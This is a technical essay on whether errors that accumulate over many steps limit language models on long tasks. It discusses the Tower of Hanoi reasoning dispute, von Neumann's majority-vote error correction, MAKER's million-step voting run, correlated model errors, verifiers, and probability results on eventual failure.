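In a May 2026 post, Miranda suggests measuring success at different lengths in systems with a strict verifier, such as the type-checker of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. If the two-state model fitted the results better than LeCun's formula, the important difference would be between language models with and without a verifier, rather than between language models and other designs. The post presents this as a hypothesis and reports no results.

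Existing data do not establish whether models recover from errors. With constant e and u, the two-state curve drops most steeply at the start and then flattens, so it cannot produce an accuracy cliff. But the models that showed such a cliff had no external verifier, and a single wrong symbol in the final answer counted as failure. METR's agents can run code and respond to error messages, and their success rates fall more slowly than an exponential. Recovery would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow individual runs on tasks of equal difficulty and record when an agent makes an error and whether it recovers.

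## What the Tower of Hanoi dispute shows about which limit applies

In June 2025, a team at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed completely at the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzle passed a modest size. Critics replied that the models had too little room to write out their answers, that some of the test problems had no solution, and that the scoring counted any mistake as a failure. Sikka and Sikka cited the same experiments to support their computational limit. The puzzle is simple enough that we can check which of these explanations fits.

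The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move to the third peg, the other n − 1 discs must move to the middle peg, and afterwards they must move again onto the largest disc. The minimum number of moves M(n) is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

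Each move is easy to find. In the shortest solution, every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed cyclic order, and every even-numbered move is the only legal move of another disc. A model can find each disc's position by looking up where that disc last went, much as the simulated Turing machine looks up the latest symbol in a cell. So neither the fixed depth of a single pass nor undecidability explains a failure at eight discs.

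### What the Apple team measured

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends of a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

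"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. It also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal solution, even if it wasn't the shortest.

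On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five discs, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. On River Crossing, they mostly failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves, and typically made their first mistake around the fourth move.

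The models reasoned more as the puzzle grew, then less near the point of collapse, although most answers were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports a test in which the prompt included the solution algorithm, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The paper calls this surprising because following a procedure should take less computation than discovering one. That is a fair point about the Tower of Hanoi, where the procedure dictates every move. But the Checker Jumping procedure tries moves in turn and backs up when they fail, so a model following it would still have to search.

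### The objections and the answers to them

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) say in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that it began as a joke, but they consider some of its criticisms legitimate.

Lawsen's first objection is that the longest solutions don't fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 discs takes 40,950 tokens and the one for 13 takes 81,910. Failures above 12 discs are therefore not evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a revised version of their paper. But the solution for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens. In an earlier version of the comment, Lawsen had assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which put the limit at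 six or seven discs, close to the observed collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit.

Lawsen argues instead that the models cut their answers short, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes early, at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight discs and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Stopping early would not by itself make the earlier moves illegal. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the small model Qwen3-4B, working on seven discs without a reasoning mode, made its first illegal move at move 23. It continued to move 63 and then said it had finished, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

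In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position where the last one ended. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten discs, and the model still failed consistently from about eight discs, so short answers were not enough to prevent the collapse. The method may also have made each request harder, because a model starting partway through has to work out how much of the plan is already done.

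Lawsen correctly objected that the original experiments counted unsolvable cases of River Crossing as failures, since six or more pairs cannot cross with a three-person boat. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases but maintained that their conclusion stood, because the models had already failed with three pairs. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, another model of the time, had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a two-person boat. It also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which takes almost 200 crossings. The larger boat makes the puzzle easy because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so no actor ever leaves their agent. The model did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work.

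Another objection is that one wrong move spoils the whole answer. Lawsen uses the same formula as LeCun to calculate that a model with 99.99 percent accuracy per token would write 10,000 tokens without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Lawsen does not accept this as proof of a fundamental limit, because the calculation assumes that models cannot adapt to their own weaknesses. Shojaee and colleagues answered the objection by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from choosing each token. The model then failed at eight discs, whereas with sampling it solved 18.2 percent of attempts at eight and collapsed at nine.

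This makes it unlikely that random sampling caused most of the wrong moves. But a network can also give a wrong token the highest score, and those errors accumulate too. The test was also smaller than it appears, because there is only one puzzle for each number of discs, and repeated attempts at temperature zero should produce nearly the same answer.

Finally, Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, while writing out the moves would take about 330,000. He had the budget for only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues respond that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning, just as a student who solves an integral with software has not shown an understanding of calculus. Even if so, a model that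 can recall the program has the algorithm. Their own test, in which supplying the algorithm made no difference, also suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the procedure.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares three explanations with the results for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Test | Missing algorithm | Too little output | Accumulated error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the algorithm | Accuracy rises | No change | Little change | Little change |
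| Ask for a program | Failure | Success | Success | Success, in a few trials |
| Ask for a few moves at a time | Failure | Success | Little change | Failure from about eight discs |
| Find the first wrong move | Early | None before the answer breaks off | Possible at any point | Early |

Accumulated error is the limit that fits best. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) also uses this formula, with 2ⁿ − 1 moves as the number of steps. A 50 percent chance of success therefore requires an error rate per move of about 0.693/(2ⁿ − 1).

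| Discs | Moves | Error rate for 50% success | Tokens at ten per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2.2% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.27% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.07% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.017% | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0.002% | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.00007% | 10.5 million |

Each extra disc halves the permitted error rate, so a model that becomes ten times more accurate gains only about three discs. (A system that corrects errors along the way can do far better, and one has completed the puzzle with 20 discs.)

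Under the formula, a constant error rate also looks like a sudden collapse. A model that gets 0.1 percent of moves wrong succeeds 77 percent of the time with eight discs, 36 percent with ten and 2 percent with twelve. The drop looks sudden when accuracy is plotted against the number of discs because going from eight discs to twelve makes the solution sixteen times as long.

A constant error rate still doesn't fully explain the Apple results. If Claude's near-perfect accuracy with five discs was 95 percent, its error rate was about 0.17 percent per move. At that rate, it would have succeeded 66 percent of the time with eight discs and 18 percent with ten, but its actual accuracy was near zero from eight discs onward. Errors per move must have been more frequent on the larger puzzles, as in the running-total experiments and Raju and Netrapalli's formula for attention noise. Claude also made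 its first mistake earlier with 12 discs (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100).

Accumulated error also doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on the largest puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues warn that total token counts are misleading in their step-by-step test because a run ends at its first mistake. But tokens per request also fell once the puzzle became too hard, which fits Lawsen's suggestion that models stop early.

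When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four discs. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Those runs failed because the models lost track of the plan, and counting illegal moves would not have revealed the problem.

### Simple tasks made longer

Malek and colleagues found a similar decline on tasks that people would find tedious rather than difficult, such as counting words, evaluating logical formulas and planning trips. One task was to count how often each word on a list appeared in a paragraph. The score was the share of problems a model solved in at least one of five attempts. With six words to count, DeepSeek-R1 scored 95 percent on the shorter paragraphs and 35 percent on the longer ones. OpenAI's o1 still scored 95 percent on the longer paragraphs, but fell below 40 percent on much longer texts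 when it had to count three or more words.

They attribute the failures partly to small errors that add up over many steps, and partly to models overlooking relevant words in long texts or guessing instead of doing the work. These causes are hard to separate in the word-counting task because a longer paragraph both requires more steps and contains more text to search.

Malek and colleagues also found errors unrelated to length. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words to make each one trivial. The models did well on the originals but often failed the easy versions because they reused reasoning from the original solution. Every model did better when the same easy problem appeared in a different setting, such as one with football fans instead of chameleons. This supports Shojaee and colleagues' suggestion that familiarity with a puzzle matters as well as its length, and that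 River Crossing was hard partly because large examples are rare on the web.

In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues reported results on nine tasks, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) and three of the Apple puzzles. They tested six models without tools, among them GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, at five or more difficulty levels per task. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. These models are newer than those in the original dispute but older than the strongest models of autumn 2026.

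GPT-5 Pro had the best overall record, with about 80 percent of its answers correct. It solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth. In complexity theory, satisfiability is much harder, because no known method solves every case in polynomial time. But a satisfiability answer is short, with one value for each variable, while a Hanoi solution doubles in length with each added disc. This contrast favours explanations based on answer length over those based on problem difficulty.

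The results from Utsho and colleagues don't show whether accumulated error or too little output limited the models. The study uses "collapse" for any answer that is incomplete or unreadable within the token budget, and "fail" for a readable answer that breaks the rules. Four of the six models collapsed on the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, so they may have run out of tokens, stopped early or departed from the required format. The format may also have mattered in Sudoku, where the models almost always failed, even on the first level. The prompt asked for the grid as a single string of 81 characters, and any deviation counted as a failure.

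Utsho and colleagues take the sudden drops in accuracy as evidence that models match patterns, because they would expect accuracy to fall gradually if the models followed an algorithm. Their own formula contradicts this for the Tower of Hanoi. A model that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant chance of error at each move would also show a sudden drop, because every added disc doubles the number of moves it has to get right.

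## Whether errors can be corrected faster than they arise

Errors accumulated in early computers as they do in LeCun's formula. A machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, performs about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in eight hours, and one faulty operation can spoil the result. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, provided that each part fails rarely enough. Language-model systems now use a version of this method.

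### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In von Neumann's model, every component gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others. Without correction, errors gradually destroy information. If a memory cell refreshes one bit every cycle and flips it by mistake 1 percent of the time, the probability that the bit is right falls to 57 percent after 100 cycles and approaches 50 percent in the long run.

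The remedy is to run three copies of a machine and feed their outputs into a component that returns the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority component can fail too, so the new error rate is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose ε is 1 percent and each copy is wrong 5 percent of the time. The majority is then wrong 1.7 percent of the time. Taking a majority of three such majorities lowers the rate to 1.1 percent, and further rounds bring it to about 1.03 percent. If ε is 20 percent, the same procedure raises the error rate from 5 percent to 20, then to 26, and eventually toward 50. The threshold between these two outcomes is ε = 1/6.

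This calculation assumes that the three inputs to every majority component have independent errors, which is impossible to arrange throughout an arbitrary circuit. Von Neumann's rigorous construction works only if ε is below 0.73 percent. Each additional step also roughly triples the number of components it needs, so a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components.

He then described a method that needs fewer components and carries each signal on a bundle of wires. If at least 93 percent of the wires are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7 percent are on, it means "no". After each operation, extra components compare wires within the bundle and remove errors before they accumulate. This works if ε is below 1.07 percent. When ε is 0.5 percent, a bundle of 20,000 wires malfunctions less than once in 10¹⁸ operations. The vacuum-tube machine would need about 14,000 wires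 per bundle to run for eight hours between errors, and a quarter more wires would make it 1,600 times as reliable.

The bundles are necessary because a result on a single wire can never be more reliable than the last component that handled it. A system built around a language model has an advantage because an ordinary program counts the model's votes, and the processor running it makes mistakes so rarely that we can set ε to zero for the counting. The new error rate is 3η² − 2η³, which is smaller than η whenever η is below one half. The threshold therefore rises from 1/6 to 1/2, and repeated voting can bring the error rate as close to zero as we like. Gacs (1989), in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, notes that designs for reliable serial computers have to exempt some part of the machine from faults. In a language-model system, the exempt parts are the vote counter and the stored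 record of the task.

### Voting until one answer is ahead by k

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In their system, MAKER, each call to the model performs a single move. The prompt contains the procedure, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The next call starts with a fresh prompt, so the model never sees a long record of its own earlier work. For every move, the software repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards responses that are too long or badly formatted.

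To work out how often this procedure chooses correctly, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original, whatever w is. The wrong answer therefore wins ((1 − p)/p)^k times as often as the right one. Since one of them eventually wins, the probability of choosing the right answer is

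P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the odds in favour of the right answer are 9³ to 1, or 729 to 1. A step that was wrong one time in ten is now wrong about one time in 730.

A task of s steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. To succeed with probability t, the system needs

k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

For long tasks, t^(−1/s) − 1 is close to −ln(t)/s. With t = 0.9, the requirement becomes k ≥ ln(9.5s) / ln(p/(1 − p)), which grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At p = 0.9, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task nine times as long. The table gives the lead needed for a 90 percent chance of completing the whole task.

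| Accuracy of one vote | k for a million steps | k for a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 5 |

Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so a million steps at p = 0.99 and k = 4 take about 4.1 million calls. Without voting, a model with that accuracy would complete the task about once in 10⁴³⁶⁵ attempts. Under these assumptions, voting easily corrects random errors faster than they accumulate.

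Voting has to happen at every step, not just at the end. If each call covered 1,000 steps, hardly any two responses would match, because most would contain a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that, at a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99, the million-step task would cost more than 10,000 times as much as it does with one step per call.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the accuracy of several models on random moves from the puzzle. The error rate per move stayed stable as the number of discs increased, unlike in the experiments where a model wrote one long answer. Although o3-mini made fewer errors, they chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, because it had the lowest expected cost among the proprietary models. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 random moves, there was no move that gpt-4.1-mini got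 wrong in both runs.

With k = 3, the system then solved the 20-disc puzzle, completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

Some moves were harder than others. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. Both were wrong more often than that, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Responses over about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones, so the final system discarded any response over 750 tokens.

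Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The third peg held eleven discs, with disc 14 at the bottom and disc 2 on top. In the wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook disc 14 for the top disc and therefore moved disc 13 onto that peg. The right move eventually won, and its lead kept growing when they drew more samples. If the model had misread the list of discs slightly more often, the wrong move would have won and the run would have failed.

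### When a wrong answer is the likeliest

By the same formula, when there are two possible answers and p is below one half, a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

| Accuracy of one vote | Success with k = 3 | Success with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 1.7% |

Voting finds the answer that the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. A model that is right 40 percent of the time gets 40 percent of such questions right with a single sample, and voting removes even that chance. (With more than two possible answers, 40 percent can be enough, as long as the wrong votes are spread so that no single wrong answer gets more.)

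On hard questions, a majority vote over a model's answers is often less likely to be right than a single answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. The majority vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger than the losses. In a task where every step has to be right, those gains would not make up for the losses.

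Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found the same problem in Checker Jumping. They gave models the solution strategy, had them make one move per call, and sampled answers for each move until one led by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini completed the puzzle 76 percent of the time with 11 checkers of each colour, 16 percent with 12, and never with 13, which takes only 195 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8 percent on any move. On Checker Jumping, it was close to zero on most moves but above 50 percent on a few. One such move is enough to make the whole run fail, however many votes the system collects.

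The LEAD method has the model predict the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, so the votes for a move come from several starting points. GPT-5.2's hardest move with 15 checkers of each colour shows why this helps. The model got it right half the time when starting from that position, 74 percent of the time when starting one move earlier, and every time when starting two moves earlier. A high error rate on one prompt therefore doesn't always mean that the model can't make the move. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour in 76 percent of runs, using about 7 million tokens per solution compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

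### Correlated errors

When a system sends the same prompt to a model several times, the random draws are independent. But across a set of questions, errors on repeated attempts are correlated, because some questions are much harder for the model than others. If one attempt at a question is wrong, the question is probably hard, so the next attempt is more likely to be wrong too.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard formula for how this affects voting. If each of N votes is right with probability p, and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the share of right votes is

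p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

As the number of votes N grows, the variance of their average approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero, where p is the probability that each vote is correct and ρ is the correlation between any two votes. With a correlation of 0.25, averaging any number of votes reduces the variance no more than averaging four independent votes would.

However, the correlation alone does not determine how well voting works. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the error rate of the majority approaches the share of situations in which a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time on average on each of two sets of yes-or-no questions. In the first set, it is always right on half of the questions and right 60 percent of the time on the rest. In the second, it is right 90 percent of the time on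 four fifths of the questions and 40 percent of the time on the rest. The correlation is 0.25 in both sets, yet voting brings accuracy close to 100 percent in the first and leaves it at 80 percent in the second.

Models often repeat their mistakes. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to stand in for individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of the voters, and a Llama model did so for 84 to 90 percent. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the errors for the worst-represented group.

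Reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared almost 75,000 samples from five benchmarks, using the same models with only the reasoning mode switched on or off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The harm was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which the answers varied enough for voting to matter.

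Using several models should help correct errors if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In the collection with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In the collection with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. This suggests that models may become less useful as checks on one another as they improve.

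In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates that if each model is right 80 percent of the time, a vote among an unlimited number of them would still leave between 21 and 90 percent of a single model's errors, given the correlations measured between different model families. The range is wide because the result depends on which models vote, and the estimate assumes that all pairs of voters are equally correlated.

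These results mostly concern factual knowledge or judgement, where models may have learned the same misconception from similar training text. On Checker Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different moves. A mixed group of models might therefore get past the moves that stop each model on its own, though Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

### Who supplies the steps

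MAKER's success also depended on its human-written prompt, which stated the complete rule for choosing each move. Meyerson and colleagues chose this setup to test execution separately from planning. The run therefore shows that a system can follow a known procedure for a million steps, but not that a model can find the procedure or divide an unfamiliar problem into steps small enough to vote on.

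Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version on multiplication. The model itself proposed ways to split a problem into two smaller ones, and other calls to the same model voted on the proposals, the answers to the parts and how to combine them. With a large enough k, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. The researchers call this experiment preliminary. It is still useful evidence that a model can divide a problem into steps itself, though multiplication has well-known methods for doing so.

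The later test by Pushkin and Abbé also used puzzles and supplied the strategy. Voting is less suited to software projects and scientific research. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so the vote counter would need to recognise equivalent answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model for this, but then the counting would no longer be almost error-free. The number of steps is also unknown in advance, and a bad plan can pass every vote on its individual steps.

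### Models that check their own work

A model can also review an answer without any new information, but this helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a review corrects 30 percent of the wrong ones but spoils 10 percent of the right ones. That makes six rescues and eight regressions, so accuracy falls to 78 percent.

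It is harder for a review to correct more errors than it introduces when the original answers are good. If a model gets 999 of every 1,000 steps right, a review that always fixes the wrong step but introduces errors into two right ones doubles the error rate. A review therefore has to be extremely reliable to improve a long chain of easy steps.

A model's confidence is little help in identifying which of its answers to a question is right. Bahuguna examined answers from Qwen2.5-7B that disagreed with its most common answer to the same question. In at least half of them, the model gave the letter it chose more than 700 million times the probability of the next option. By then it had already written a chain of thought that led to that letter. Confidence did help to distinguish questions the model tended to get right from those it tended to get wrong. Althoubi tried many ways of giving some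 votes more weight than others. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a simple majority vote.

LEAD is evidence that models can correct some errors without outside feedback. Predicting several moves ahead can expose a contradiction that the model would miss by considering only the next move. But this does not work reliably for every model and step, and o4-mini became slightly less accurate on easy moves when it looked ahead. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their running totals, but this did not fully stop earlier errors from causing new ones.

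### Verifiers

Unlike voting, a verifier can recover a right answer that the model rarely gives. Suppose a model gets a step right 10 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 90 percent. Voting would almost always choose the wrong answer. But if a verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, the system can try again until an answer passes. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

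Real verifiers make mistakes. If a verifier accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability f, the odds that an accepted answer is right are

(p / (1 − p)) × (a / f)

Suppose 40 percent of answers are right (p = 0.4), and the verifier accepts every right answer (a = 1) and 1 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.01). The odds that an accepted answer is right are then about 67 to 1, so 98.5 percent of accepted answers are right. Voting until one answer leads by ten votes would instead pick the right answer only 1.7 percent of the time. But if the verifier accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, a/f is 1 and accepted answers are no more likely to be right than unchecked ones.

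Even a simple check can make a large difference. MAKER's software rejected any position that did not list each of the 20 discs exactly once, so it was already a weak verifier. With a few more lines of code to test whether a move was legal, it would have rejected both of the wrong responses to move 10,241 that Meyerson and colleagues print, since disc 13 cannot go on top of disc 2. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini typically failed on its hardest moves because it left one checker out of a long row, and GPT-5.2 because it added one. A program that counted the checkers would have caught these errors. Pushkin and Abbé's test of voting did not include MAKER's rule for discarding suspect outputs, so it probably understates how well the full method would do on Checker Jumping, though they doubt that such a rule would catch systematic errors in general.

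A second language model is a more flexible but less independent verifier. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. Shared mistakes raise f in the formula, and repeating the check with the same model does not lower it.

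Formal proof checkers avoid this problem. In a language such as Lean, every inference has to follow from stated rules, and a small conventional program checks them all. A false line fails the check even if it looks convincing to every language model. The system can therefore discard bad attempts and keep trying, and a long proof is almost no more likely than a short one to be accepted when it is false.

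A proof checker cannot ensure that the model finds a proof, and it guarantees only the statement written in the formal language. If someone translates "every route is at least 1,000 kilometres long" into a formula that leaves out some roads, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. For much everyday work, such as judging whether a contract is fair, nobody has written a formal statement that a program could check.

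## Whether random error guarantees failure even for the most capable model

Voting and verifiers can greatly reduce a model's error rate, but they rarely bring it to exactly zero. Whether the remaining error means that even the most capable model must eventually fail depends on whether it faces one task, tasks of growing length, or an endless series of tasks.

### One task, longer tasks and endless work

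Random error does not guarantee failure on a single task with a finite number of steps, provided that the model always has some chance of getting the next step right. The success rate is the product of those chances, so it is always above zero, though it can be tiny. A model with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step completes a million-step task about once in 10⁴³⁴ attempts, which in practice means never, while a model that makes one error per billion steps completes it 99.9 percent of the time.

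If tasks keep getting longer while the uncorrected error rate per step stays the same, the success rate tends to zero. LeCun is right about this case, although each task is finite and so none is certain to fail. The success rate need not tend to zero if the error rate falls quickly enough as tasks get longer. For example, an error rate of 0.1/n per step on tasks of n steps keeps the success rate at about 90 percent at every length.

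A model given an endless series of tasks will eventually fail with probability 1 if its chance of failing the next task never drops below some positive floor f, even after a long run of successes. Its chance of completing N tasks without failing is at most (1 − f)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows. For example, a model with a constant 0.01 percent chance of failure succeeds at 99.99 percent of its tasks on average, but has a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 tasks without failing and a 0.005 percent chance of completing 100,000.

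To guarantee eventual failure, a floor on the chance of error has to persist after a run of successes. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of containing a defect that makes it fail every task, and never fails without the defect. Before its first use, each future task has a 1 percent chance of failing, yet there is a 99 percent chance that the system will never fail. One success shows that the defect is absent, and the chance of failure drops to zero.

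### When the chance of failure keeps falling

Now suppose that correction improves as the work goes on, so that the ith task fails with probability at most δ/i². The chance of ever failing is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

δ(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = δπ²/6 ≈ 1.65δ

If δ is 1 percent, the model has a more than 98 percent chance of never failing, even though each task may carry some risk of failure.

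Two theorems, the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, describe the general situation. By the first, if the failure chances of all the tasks add up to a finite number, then with probability 1 only finitely many tasks fail, whether or not the failures are independent. By the second, if the failures are independent and their chances add up to infinity, then with probability 1 infinitely many tasks fail. The table shows the chance that no task fails when failures are independent.

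| Failure chance of the ith task | After 10,000 tasks | After a million tasks | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 37% | 4 × 10⁻⁴²% | 0 |
| 1%/i | 91% | 87% | 0 |
| 1%/i² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

In the middle row, failure is certain because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the chance of having had no failures falls to one half only after about 10³⁰ tasks.

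The second lemma does need independence. Suppose a system draws one random number between 0 and 1 at the start, and fails the ith task if that number is below 0.01/i. Its chances of failure are those in the middle row and add up to infinity, but the system has a 99 percent chance of never failing.

To make the chance of failure on the ith task fall like 1/i², a system has to do more error correction on later tasks. Suppose each task has 1,000 steps, each vote is right 99 percent of the time, and the system follows MAKER's rule of sampling until one answer leads by k votes. To keep the ith task's failure chance below 1%/i², a lead of three votes is enough for the first task, six for the thousandth, nine for the millionth and twelve for the billionth. The amount of sampling needed per task grows slowly but without limit.

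A system of fixed size can't do this. If it takes 1,000 votes on a step and each is wrong 1 percent of the time, all of them will be wrong with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The chance of error can't fall below that, so failure is certain over an endless series of tasks. But a machine that had performed a billion tasks every second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10²⁶, far too few to make such an error likely.

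Correlated errors set a much higher minimum failure rate. If one task in a million contains a step that the model usually gets wrong, adding votes on that step makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The average chance of failure then stays at about one in a million or above, however many votes the system uses.

### Where a floor could come from

Sampling is the most obvious source of random error. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so at any temperature above zero a model could write any wrong token. How often it does so depends on how far the right token outscores the wrong ones. If there are 100,000 wrong tokens and each scores 20 below the right one, the chance of drawing a wrong token at temperature 1 is about one in 5,000. With a gap of 30, it is about one in 100 million. A model with fixed weights may therefore have a minimum error rate, but a better model can have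 a far lower one. Software can also discard all but the ten highest-scoring tokens before the draw, which reduces the probability of the others to exactly zero, but a wrong token among the ten can still be drawn.

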